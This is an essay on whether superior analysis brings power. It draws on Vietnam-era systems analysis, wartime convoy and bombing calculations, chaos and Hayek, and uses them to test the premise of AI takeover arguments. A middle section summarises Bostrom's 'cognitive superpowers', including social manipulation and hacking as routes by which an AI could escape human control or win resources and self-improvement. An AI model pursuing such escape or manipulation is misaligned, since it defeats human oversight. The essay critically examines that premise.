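# The limits of intelligence as a source of power: failures of analytical modelling in policy and war

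## What analytical modelling is, and how it came to guide policy and war

Analytical modelling is the use of data, mathematics, simulation or structured games to predict what a policy or military action will do. Governments began using it seriously during the Second World War and have relied on it ever since. Some have failed to get the result they wanted despite having more data, more computing power and better-trained analysts than their opponents. The best-documented case is the United States in Vietnam.

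Late in the Vietnam War, a story went round the US Army that in 1969 officials of the incoming Nixon administration had fed a Pentagon computer everything they could count about the United States and North Vietnam, including population, gross national product, factories, tanks, ships, aircraft and men under arms. When they asked it when the United States would win, it took only a moment to answer, "You won in 1964!" The most quoted version is in Colonel Harry Summers's *On Strategy*, a study of the war that the Army War College first published in 1981. When he retold the story in *Lessons* (Summers 1983), he added "so the story goes".

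Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* gives another version of this anecdote, from the military historian James Willbanks. In his version, the computer runs all weekend in 1967 and on Monday produces a card giving the date of victory as 1965. Willbanks calls the story apocryphal. The nearest real thing Nextgov could find was an October 1967 newspaper item about a "victory index", a single statistic meant to combine infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Senior intelligence officials had failed to devise one and had orders to keep trying. The story is therefore no evidence of what any computer did, though it is decent evidence of what soldiers thought of the analysts.

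Still, the joke has a point. The listed inputs all measure what a country can do, but the question was whether someone else would give up.

### Capability, power and control

Capability is what a person, organisation or machine can do at a defined task. Power is the ability to bring about intended outcomes when others resist or fail to cooperate. Control is the lasting power to keep a situation in an intended state as others respond. The strategic outcome is the political result a government seeks from a war or policy, as distinct from the targets it hits or the tasks it completes.

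President Lyndon Johnson told a story that illustrates the difference. Alain Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalled hearing it at the White House in about 1966, when he was the Pentagon's head of systems analysis. As a young congressman, Johnson had tried to get electricity to the farms in his district. He and his constituents did all the groundwork, but they needed a big electric company to cooperate, and its head refused. Johnson berated him. Afterwards an older man congratulated Johnson on the speech and said that it is a lot easier to tell a man to go to hell than to make him go.

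Nobody doubted Johnson's capability as an organiser or an orator. Power would have meant getting electric lines built against the company's wishes, and control would have meant keeping the current flowing years later, after the company had looked for ways out. The strategic outcome was electricity on the farms, and the speech did nothing to bring it about.

"Intelligence" also needs defining, because governments use the word for two different things. In this report, the word on its own means the ability to reason, learn and plan. In "intelligence agency" and "intelligence estimate", it refers to secret information-gathering. An agency can have many secrets but reason poorly, or the reverse. The dispute over Vietnam and similar cases is about whether more intelligence in the first sense brings power.

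### From radar stations to the Pentagon

The analytical modelling used in the Pentagon in the 1960s had its origins in work on radar. In 1936 a few Royal Air Force officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began experiments at Biggin Hill on how to use the new radar stations to direct fighters to incoming bombers. The experiments took eighteen months to two years, and all of Fighter Command adopted the resulting technique. The official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), credits the technique with winning the Battle of Britain.

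The name "operational research" dates from 1938 and apparently came from A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station at Bawdsey on the Suffolk coast. It means the scientific study of operations already under way, to improve them. One Bawdsey team ran test flights and redrew their tracks to measure the radar stations' errors in direction. It also found that air force operators with six months of daily practice read the sets better than the scientists did. During the war, operational research sections spread to the bomber force and to the fight against U-boats, including the defence of convoys. The US Navy and the US Eighth Air Force set up their own sections in 1942, but the German armed forces had no equivalent.

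This wartime work involved little modelling. The historian William Thomas, writing in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), describes it as mostly gathering and sifting evidence on whether a tactic needed rethinking. The models came from a related activity called warfare analysis, which helped engineers choose between designs. To decide how an aircraft's guns should trade off calibre, rate of fire, accuracy and weight, for example, analysts put those quantities into a probability model of a fight and compared the expected results. After the war, warfare analysis grew into systems analysis, which compared policy options by cost and effect.

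That change made the analysts' advice harder to check. An operational researcher who recommended a new tactic could compare it with the next month's reported results, but an analyst comparing two unbuilt missiles for a hypothetical war had no results to check against.

Systems analysis developed at RAND. The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND with Douglas Aircraft in the winter of 1945–46 to keep the civilian scientists who had helped win the war, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948. According to RAND's *Our History*, its mathematicians and engineers aimed to create a science of war, and they built a room-sized computer, JOHNNIAC, in the basement. Through the 1950s the economics department under Charles Hitch estimated what weapons would cost and achieve. Enthoven joined RAND in 1956, and by 1959 he was frustrated. He thought the studies were good and the problems important,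 but the studies seemed to end up in the files. Hitch suggested he take a year's leave and see the Pentagon from the inside.

The files opened soon afterwards. Robert McNamara, a former Harvard Business School teacher who had just become president of the Ford Motor Company, took office as Secretary of Defense on 21 January 1961. He made Hitch his comptroller, and Hitch phoned Enthoven.

According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Defense Department's official history, analysts started from the flaws of existing systems and listed possible courses of action. They estimated each option's lifetime cost by adding yearly operation, maintenance and training costs to the purchase price, discounting later costs to present value. (At a discount rate r, a dollar due in year t counts as 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today.) They also estimated what each option would achieve, then compared the options.

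In a memorandum of September 1961, Hitch's analysts calculated that the price of 45 more B-52 bombers would buy 250 protected Minuteman missiles, or six Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. They concluded that missiles were the better weapon against most targets and all of the most important ones. The armed services wanted about $10 billion more than McNamara's office proposed to spend, but the analysts found that the extra forces would destroy very few additional targets. McNamara went on to cap the force at 1,000 Minutemen, 41 Polaris submarines and 630 B-52s. The analysis gave him a sort of power, since it changed what the United States built over the objections of generals, but those generals worked for him.

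The generals objected strongly. Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, said he was alarmed by the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual. The Historical Office holds that the method caused controversy mainly because McNamara used it to draw decisions into his own office. In September 1965 McNamara made the work permanent under an Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis, and appointed Enthoven to the post. Enthoven (2019) recounts in *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* that in 1966 President Johnson told every department in the executive branch to set up an office on the same model.

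The new office's listed duties concerned force structures, weapons, manpower, transport and ammunition. They covered what to buy and how much of it, but not how to fight in Vietnam, where the first American combat troops had landed that spring.

### What the computers did

*Computers, Electronic Data, and the Vietnam War* (Harrison, 1988) describes Vietnam as the first war that a government ran with the full-scale help of electronic data. The White House and the Pentagon had computers by 1965, and the American command in Saigon had its own by 1968. The National Archives' *Electronic Records Relating to the Vietnam War* lists surviving files on ground actions, air sorties, naval gunfire, herbicide spraying, attacks on civilians, and medals. Another set comes from the Hamlet Evaluation System, a monthly security rating of South Vietnamese hamlets.

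The machines stored these reports, tallied them by month and place, and turned some of them into scores. *Information About Records Relating to the Operations Analysis (OPSANAL) System*, an archival guide, explains that staff also combined files on enemy bases, troop concentrations, air strikes and incidents, and used computer plotters to overlay them as maps. They hoped to spot changing patterns, which a person had to do by eye. In October 1971 the US foreign aid agency captioned a photograph of one IBM machine with its speed, more than 100,000 arithmetical calculations a second, according to the Virtual Vietnam Archive's *Vietnam. Science and Technology. Computers* (1971). A computer like that could total a year of sorties very quickly, but it could not reason about a question such as "When will we win?"

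The war in Vietnam was too large for any commander to follow without tallies. Thomas Thayer, who led a Pentagon analysis team in Saigon and later another in Washington, counted 44 provinces, 260 districts and 11,000 hamlets, with some 3,500 enemy actions and 35,000 tactical air sorties every month. But in Thayer's account, which Harrison quotes, counting became a huge effort while analysis remained a trivial one. Enthoven likewise held that the problem was too little analysis, not too much. Both men had run the analysis and had reputations to protect, so their testimony isn't conclusive. Still, a large amount of data is poor evidence of serious modelling, and the popular picture of a war fought by computer tends to confuse the two.

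### The war in outline

The Geneva Conference of 1954 divided Vietnam between a communist government in Hanoi and an anti-communist one in Saigon. The Saigon government fought the Viet Cong, southern communist guerrillas backed by Hanoi, and increasingly the North Vietnamese army itself. To contain communism, the United States tried to keep South Vietnam independent of the North. It sent advisers and, from the spring of 1965, combat troops. There were 60,000 Americans in South Vietnam in June 1965, 268,000 a year later and around half a million at the peak.

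Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, directed US forces in the South. General William Westmoreland led it during the build-up. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collected information and wrote estimates for Washington but did not make policy. President Johnson, for example, decided to keep ground troops out of the North because he feared that China would intervene. Summers notes that CIA estimates from 1965–67 played down that danger unless the United States invaded the North.

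At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked throughout South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and American public support for the war, which had already been slipping, fell much further. Nixon began bringing troops home in 1969 and finished in 1973. In the spring of 1975, the North Vietnamese army invaded with tanks and took the country.

Summers was in Hanoi that April with an American negotiating team. He told a North Vietnamese colonel that the North had never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. The colonel replied, "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant."

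### Three positions

One position is that better analysis is a general source of power, so a failure like Vietnam means the analysis was poor or there was too little of it. Another is that analysis has limits, because much of what determines the outcome of a war or a policy is hard to measure or predict, or changes in response to what the analyst's side does. A third is that whether analysis becomes power depends on institutions and authority, since an organisation can ignore, distort or overrule a correct answer.

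Enthoven's complaint about too little analysis belongs with the first position. Richard Goodwin, a speechwriter for Kennedy and Johnson quoted by Nextgov, expressed the second when he accused Washington of "calculating the incalculable", meaning Hanoi's intentions and the loyalties of peasants. The essayist Stephen Pimentel (2025) restated it, arguing that even accurate counts of the dead could not measure an enemy's resilience. *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (Komer, 1972) examines the institutional constraints on the war. Robert Komer wrote it after running the American side of the pacification programme, the effort to bring the rural population under Saigon's protection and authority. Enthoven's memory of good RAND studies going into the files also clearly illustrates the third position, so one person can fit more than one.

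A single war will support almost any moral that a reader brings to it. RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968) opens with the warning that the worst of Vietnam's disasters may turn out to be the lessons people draw from it. The positions do, however, lead to different expectations on a number of questions that have evidence behind them:

- Did the analysts in Vietnam misjudge the war, or did they judge it correctly and lose the argument? Wrong forecasts favour the second position, and correct ones that nobody acted on favour the third.
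- Did the numbers measure what mattered, and if they did not, were better measures within reach?
- Can an opponent cancel an analytical advantage by changing its own behaviour?
- Does modelling do better where nobody is shooting back, as in city government, planned economies and peacetime warning? If an adaptive enemy is the whole problem, it should.
- How far ahead can anyone forecast politics and war, and do skill and computing push that distance out?
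- In the US war with Iran that began in February 2026, did AI-assisted targeting change the strategic outcome, or only the number of targets hit?
- How much can cases about human analysts, and about machines that could only tally, tell anyone about AI systems that do reason?

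## The case that better analysis brings power

Enthoven complained that Vietnam suffered from too little analysis, and took for granted that more would have helped. The most general defence of that assumption comes from people who write about AI. They hold that nearly all human power came from intelligence, so a more intelligent agent should get more of what it wants, even against opposition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues from evolution in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. Predators and prey competed for millions of years with claws, shells and venom, and no species won outright. Humans started with soft bodies, weak fingers and not even a knife, yet they eventually walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks people underrate intelligence because the word makes them picture a chess grandmaster, or a professor who would be lost outside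 a university. To those who object that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money, he answers that human brains invented both guns and money, and that charisma comes from the brain too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts *Superintelligence* (2014) from the same place but adds more steps. He writes that mental abilities gave humans better technology, which let them spread out of the forest and savanna. Farming then raised the population. More people had more ideas, and dense settlement let ideas travel and some people specialise. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen result.

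### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Reasoning, learning and planning are general abilities, so an agent that is good at them can apply them to almost any problem.
2. Machines can come to have far more of these abilities than any person or organisation.
3. **The conversion premise:** an agent that reasons better than its rivals can turn that advantage into influence over people and things, even if it starts with few resources and the rivals resist.
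4. A sufficiently intelligent machine could therefore take control from humans.

Vietnam casts doubt on the conversion premise, that greater intelligence brings greater power, which applies to governments as much as to machines. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists this premise separately as "Superpower". In that version, even an early superintelligence has the mental and physical means to control any resource on earth, humans included.

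The premise is easy to make true by definition. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. On that definition, no lost war could count against the premise, because the loser would be less intelligent by definition. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review that reconstructs Bostrom's argument, gives his definition of superintelligence as better than human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If those domains include politics and generalship, the definition already includes some of the power. If intelligence means only the ability to reason, learn and plan, the premise could be false, so it needs evidence.

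### Six superpowers

Bostrom fills in how conversion might work with a list of six "cognitive superpowers", skills in which an AI might far outdo the other agents around it. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the use of each:

- **Intelligence amplification** is skill at improving one's own mind. It produces nothing outside the machine, but it raises the other five.
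- **Strategising** lets the AI pursue distant goals and overcome opposition. It determines how well the AI uses whatever resources it has.
- **Social manipulation** wins supporters and steers what people do. An AI could also use it to talk its way out of human control.
- **Hacking** gets hardware, money and infrastructure by theft, so it needs nobody's consent. It is another way out of human control.
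- **Technology research** produces military force, surveillance and space transport.
- **Economic productivity** earns money, which can pay for the rest.

A large lead in one skill might be enough for an AI to gain power, because each skill can help it acquire the others. *Superintelligence 8* suggests, for example, that a superhumanly persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with human-level social skills might do the same with a lot of money, which it could earn or steal.

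The list explains how reasoning could bring resources, but it is not evidence that it does. Persuasion and trade depend on other people responding as planned, and Lyndon Johnson, a skilled persuader, got nothing from the electric company. Of the six skills, the Pentagon analysts had only strategising to any degree, and they used it on behalf of people who were free to ignore them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

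Humanity's rise over other animals is weak evidence about contests between people. It took a whole species many thousands of years, and Bostrom attributes much of it to population growth. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for closer precedents in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts and found three in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and lost the city to a revolt in 1520. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured it permanently. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque helped Portugal's king draw up a plan in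 1506 to seize the key ports of the Indian Ocean. By 1513 he had carried it out, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, although some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo grants that the Europeans had better technology but doubts that it was enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He therefore adds a second factor, which he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquerors knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking their word.

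Critics replied that the conquests succeeded mainly because smallpox and other Old World infections killed much of the population and wrecked chains of command. The Inca empire was already suffering a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had begun his campaign, that it killed his allies as well, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. Other critics emphasise weapons and ships. Infantry who had never met cavalry did not know how to stop a charge, and European ships gave Afonso an advantage at sea. He also took ports rather than whole civilisations.

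The role of the local allies supports both sides of the argument. At the final assault they outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to 1, so it is fair to describe the fall of Tenochtitlán as a revolt by the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours in which some Spaniards took part. But someone had to assemble that coalition, and the Spaniards ended up ruling the country.

Even if Kokotajlo is right about cunning, he attributes it to experience rather than superior reasoning. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might "perhaps" substitute for that experience, but this is the step that must be proved to support the conversion premise. The three cases are good evidence that a small force can take over a large society, but much weaker evidence that it does so through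 better analysis.

### The Atlantic convoys

The Battle of the Atlantic provides a cleaner test. German U-boats were trying to cut Britain's supply line across the ocean, and merchant ships sailed in convoys escorted by warships. The physicist Patrick Blackett ran operational research for the RAF's Coastal Command and then, from early 1942, for the Admiralty. According to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, his group was measuring how well ships and aircraft protected the convoys when it noticed that the number of ships lost hardly depended on the size of the convoy. Larger convoys would therefore lose a smaller share of their ships. Blackett checked this conclusion by asking himself how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic. The Admiralty took the group's advice and sailed larger convoys.

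Another analyst later worked out the geometry. Merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy, and escorts guard its edge. If each ship needs an area *a*, a circular convoy of *n* ships has a perimeter of 2√(π*na*), so four times as many ships need only twice the perimeter. With 180 merchant ships and 18 escorts, six convoys of 30 would get three escorts each, and two convoys of 90 would get nine each. The larger convoy's perimeter is only 1.73 times as long (the square root of three), so it has 1.73 times as many escorts per mile of perimeter.

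A bigger convoy also gives a U-boat little extra to hit. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy study of the campaign, calculates that a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from the side, can cross only three or four columns of ships, however many the convoy has. Larger convoys are easier to spot, but the range at which a U-boat finds them grows only with roughly the cube root of the number of ships. A U-boat can therefore find a convoy of 64 ships from about four times as far away as a single ship. Since there is one convoy to find instead of 64 separate ships, the number of contacts falls by a factor of about 16.

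The Navy's analysts checked this against 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column of the table gives the calculated share lost by a convoy in the middle of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% of 20 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% of 40 |
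| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% of 60 |

If each convoy lost one ship per crossing, a total of 180 ships would suffer six losses in convoys of 30 and three in convoys of 60. The large convoys in this sample had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, so the geometry of the perimeter can't explain why their ships were safer. That geometry shows what more could be gained by pooling the escorts too. In one example with pooled escorts and aircraft, the Navy's analysts estimated that a ship in a 90-ship convoy would run about a tenth of the risk of one in a 30-ship convoy.

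They admitted that the losses were too few for firm statistics, but other data support the same conclusion. The Strategist's *Graph of the week* reports a correlation of only 13% between convoy size and sinkings in the Atlantic in 1941–42.

Blackett made a similar calculation for aircraft. Between August and December 1942, convoys with U-boats in contact lost 75 ships in 43 days without air cover and 23 ships in 38 days with it. The daily losses were 1.75 and 0.60 ships, and the U-boat packs were about the same size. The covered convoys had four sorties a day on average, so each sortie saved about 0.29 of a ship. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) puts the average life of a Liberator, a long-range bomber, at about 45 sorties over the Atlantic and perhaps 20 over Germany. A Liberator would have saved about 13 ships if it flew all 45 sorties over threatened convoys, and fewer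 if some of the convoys were in no danger.

Coastal Command's scientists also found that airmen were setting their depth charges to explode too deep. A U-boat caught near the surface had no time to dive far, so shallower settings sank more of them. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German naval signals, but this helped the Admiralty steer convoys around waiting U-boats only when the decrypts arrived in time. When 13 U-boats attacked convoy ON 153 in December 1942, the codebreakers read hardly any of the relevant signals during the battle, and many not until January.

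All this counts as power in the full sense because the U-boat crews were doing their best to prevent it, with some success. By the Navy's theory, a ship in convoy should have run about a tenth of the risk of a ship sailing alone. In early 1942 it ran a fifth of the risk, with recorded losses of 4% a month in convoy and 20% for ships sailing alone. The analysts thought this was probably because U-boats called in others to attack as packs.

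Analysis also needed forces and equipment to work with. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a large official inquiry into the air war, credits the defeat of the U-boats in spring 1943 to surface ships working with long-range bombers that carried radar. Analysis also needed people who would use it. During the First World War, Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, analysed convoy defence mathematically. The Admiralty printed his analysis early in 1918 and ignored it, according to *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, whose author retrieved it from the vaults after the Second World War.

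### The 1942 bombing paper

On 30 March 1942 Churchill's chief scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann (by then Lord Cherwell), wrote a paper that used similar arithmetic to argue for bombing German houses. The RAF already had orders to bomb whole urban areas, but critics wanted the resources for the army and navy, and the paper defended the bombers.

Lindemann estimated that each new bomber would fly about 14 sorties with 3 tons of bombs, or roughly 40 tons in its lifetime. Raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns had shown that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless, so one bomber would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Half their total load, 200,000 tons, would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless if it fell on the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns. Those towns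 had 22 million inhabitants, about a third of all Germans. People in Hull had shown signs of strain after the town lost a tenth of its houses. Lindemann expected Germany's towns to suffer ten times as much, and he saw little doubt that this would break the people's spirit.

Sir Henry Tizard, a leading scientific adviser to the Air Ministry, objected that the inputs were too high. He expected 7,000 bombers, not 10,000, and thought no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. Those two corrections alone cut the estimate from 200,000 tons to 70,000. He had grounds for doubt, because a study of aerial photographs in August 1941 had found that fewer than a third of sorties came within five miles of their targets. Lindemann replied that he had done the sums for the prime minister's benefit, not as statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic anyway.

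Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* retells the dispute from the recollections of C. P. Snow, a novelist and wartime scientist. In Snow's version, Tizard thought the estimate of destruction was five times too high, Blackett independently concluded it was six times too high, and a postwar survey put the error at ten times. The figures in the Strategic Bombing Survey also point to a large error. By the end of the war, Allied bombing of every kind had destroyed or badly damaged about 20% of Germany's dwellings and made 7.5 million people homeless. That was about a third of Lindemann's figure of 22 million, and it came almost two years later than he had projected. The RAF dropped 676,000 tons of bombs in 1944 alone, far more than the 400,000 tons Lindemann had assumed all the bombers would carry in their lifetimes.

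The inference that destroying houses would lead to surrender was also wrong. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that morale fell. Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and would have voted to leave the war well before the end if they could have. But they lived in a police state, and they mostly kept going to work. Until the autumn of 1944, a city's production usually recovered within a few weeks of a raid, partly because factories tended to be on the outskirts, and German war production as a whole kept rising. Hamburg, where the RAF destroyed about a third of the houses in the summer of 1943, came closest to what Lindemann had in mind. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, told Hitler that more such attacks might bring the war to a rapid end, but no later raid caused the same shock. The heavier raids after the autumn of 1944 disrupted industry, but by then so much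 else was going wrong for Germany that the survey's investigators could not isolate the raids' effect.

Lindemann had better evidence on morale close at hand. His figures came from researchers who were studying the raids on Hull and Birmingham. In their report, finished nine days after his paper, they described anxiety but no mass anti-social behaviour, and no measurable effect on the health of either town.

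### Why the convoy sums worked

Tizard and Blackett estimated the destruction from bombing better than Lindemann did with the same data, so someone who believes that better analysis brings power can say his paper was just bad analysis. But the argument in 1942 was mostly about how many houses the bombers could destroy. Nobody on either side could calculate how many Germans would have to be made homeless to end the war.

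The convoy analysts had an easier problem. Convoys sailed every few days, so the analysts could compare many crossings and soon see whether a change was working. The number of ships sunk was also very close to what the Admiralty cared about, cargo arriving. Lindemann was extrapolating from a few British towns to a whole country, and the full results came in only after Germany had surrendered. He was also using the destruction of houses as a proxy for morale, and morale as a proxy for surrender. The conquistadors look more like the convoy analysts, if Kokotajlo is right that they were effective because they had practised doing the same thing repeatedly.

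The Admiralty's plan also depended much less on the enemy than Lindemann's, which required the Germans to give up. The Admiralty could order its own ships into bigger groups, and its plan worked as long as German torpedoes didn't suddenly get a much longer range.

One question in the Navy study, whether to use convoys at all, is more like Lindemann's. Convoys are slow, and ships spend a long time in port waiting for them to form. In a sample of American coastal shipping from June 1943, convoyed ships carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried sailing alone. Ships sailing alone would deliver more in total at first, but as sinkings mounted, convoys would overtake them after six or seven months. The answer therefore depended on how long the war would last, which the shipping records could not show.

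## The case that the world limits what analysis can deliver

People who think analysis has limits doubt that Lindemann could have predicted when German morale would break, even with better data or a better model. They have four separate reasons, which they often treat as one. Some systems magnify small errors until any forecast fails. Some knowledge is scattered among people who never pass it on. Plans depend on other people, who make mistakes, lie and refuse to cooperate. And extra skill may be worth less the further ahead someone plans. A planner can escape one of these limits and still be held back by another, as when a general has a perfect forecast of the enemy's movements but his own officers ignore it.

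### Chaos and the pinball table

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object would see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, object that it would need perfect measurements, which nobody can make. In a chaotic system, uncertainty about the present grows exponentially, so a good approximation of the present soon stops giving even a rough idea of the future.

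Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game of pinball to show how soon prediction fails. Three round bumpers of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of L between each pair. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces without losing energy. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it among the bumpers for as long as possible.

Imagine two launches in exactly the same direction, the second a tiny distance *d* to one side of the first.

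1. The two balls hit the curved bumper at slightly different places. A ball whose path would pass a distance b from the bumper's centre hits it at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Shifting the path by *d* therefore changes the angle by *d*/(R cos θ), which is at least *d*/R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference. The two balls leave in directions at least 2*d*/R apart.
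3. They travel at least L to the next bumper. By then the gap between them is at least (2L/R) × *d*.

With bumpers of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the two balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If they start an atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, twelve bounces multiply that distance by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, which leaves them at least 2.4 cm apart. If one would hit the next bumper dead centre, the other would miss it.

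The same calculation gives the forecasting horizon, the distance into the future beyond which a forecast does no better than a simple baseline. If the starting error is ε and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the horizon in bounces is ln(Δ/ε) / ln 5. In the table, Δ is 2 cm, the radius of a bumper.

| Precision of the launch | Bounces the player can forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
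| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only 4.3 bounces to the prediction horizon. In any system where errors grow exponentially, the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision. A more intelligent player might design a better launcher but would gain very little from it.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics prevents a launch more precise than an atom's width. That seems wrong for something as heavy as a steel ball, whose quantum limit is far smaller. But this hardly affects the argument, because even a millionfold improvement in precision would add fewer than nine bounces.

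Weather is the standard real-world example of chaos limiting prediction. Heninger and Johnson estimate that forecasts are useful for about ten days, after which the big simulations do worse than the historical averages for the same place. They admit that chaos is much harder to prove in messier systems, such as human brains. The pinball table is an analogy for politics or war, and only measured forecasting records can show how well it fits.

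### What a good player does instead

Good pinball players keep a ball in play for far more than 12 bounces. Heninger explains that they catch it on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the bumpers as much as they can. Critics took this as a refutation of his attempt to show a limit on skill at pinball. In their view, he had shown only that nobody can predict the ball's path through a part of the table that skilled players avoid.

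The critics also pointed out that forecasting and control are different problems. The player in the calculation acts only once, at the launch. If a machine could instead locate the ball to within a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course, the error would grow to about 5 millimetres before each correction and then shrink again. The ball could stay among the bumpers indefinitely, even though millimetre precision is only enough to forecast less than two bounces. Engineers control the turbulent plasma in fusion experiments the same way, by correcting it faster than it can escape.

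Feedback might even work on the weather. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the weather as partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, if operators adjust the inputs every day as new uncertainties grow.

Analysts can also work around chaos by forecasting a system's averages, which is often possible even when they cannot predict its details. Blackett's group did not know which merchant ships the U-boats would sink, and did not need to. The method fails when the averages themselves shift unpredictably, as Heninger and Johnson say they do in some chaotic systems.

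Chaos limits analysis mainly when a planner must commit in advance to a particular outcome and cannot correct course. Correcting course requires prompt feedback and a way to act on it, and Lindemann's plan to break German morale had neither. In war, an enemy also works against each correction, which makes events harder to steer than a plasma is for an engineer.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

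Even a perfectly predictable system would be hard to manage if the planner did not know what was in it. The economist Hayek made this case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But decisions also depend on facts about a particular time and place, such as an idle machine, a surplus in a warehouse or a ship about to sail half empty. Only a few people know each of these facts, and many are out of date within days.

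Hayek argued that collecting statistics does not solve the planner's problem, because statistics leave out local details. To produce a national total for coal, for example, an official has to add together coal of different qualities in different places. Those differences matter to a factory manager who needs a certain grade by Thursday. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

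The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Thousands of manufacturers then use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know why. So dispersed knowledge doesn't prevent coordination where there is a working market. Armies have no such market, so a company commander can't learn from a price how badly his men are needed in the next valley.

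In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that officials simplify forests, farms and cities on paper so that they can count and tax them, then remake the real ones to match. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first planting grew well, partly because of the soil that the old forest had built up, but later ones did badly. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes discard. Hayek was mostly concerned with facts a planner lacks, whereas *mētis* is skill that people gain by doing the same work in the same place for years. The radar operators at Bawdsey had this skill, and read their sets better than the scientists did.

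In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think that AI could undo much of Hayek's argument. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as a café chain with two branches might. While local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the business does better if they own their cafés, because owners have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Once software can record that knowledge and copy it to headquarters, this advantage disappears, and central ownership can work better because it helps the branches coordinate.

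The better the managers could do alone, the larger those benefits must be. In the model, central ownership is always better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that return the manager could get without headquarters. If α is a half, a λ above 2.5 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give the real example of Walmart, whose analysts in Arkansas can now use till records to learn things about stock and customers that Hayek would have expected only a shopkeeper to know.

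In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, a Project Syndicate column reprinted by Addis Fortune (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu points out that Hayek was writing about adaptation to change, so he cared about how people create information as well as how they use it. Even an all-powerful language model could not collect information that people have not yet created. For example, nobody can record whether a new product sells until a shopkeeper tries selling it.

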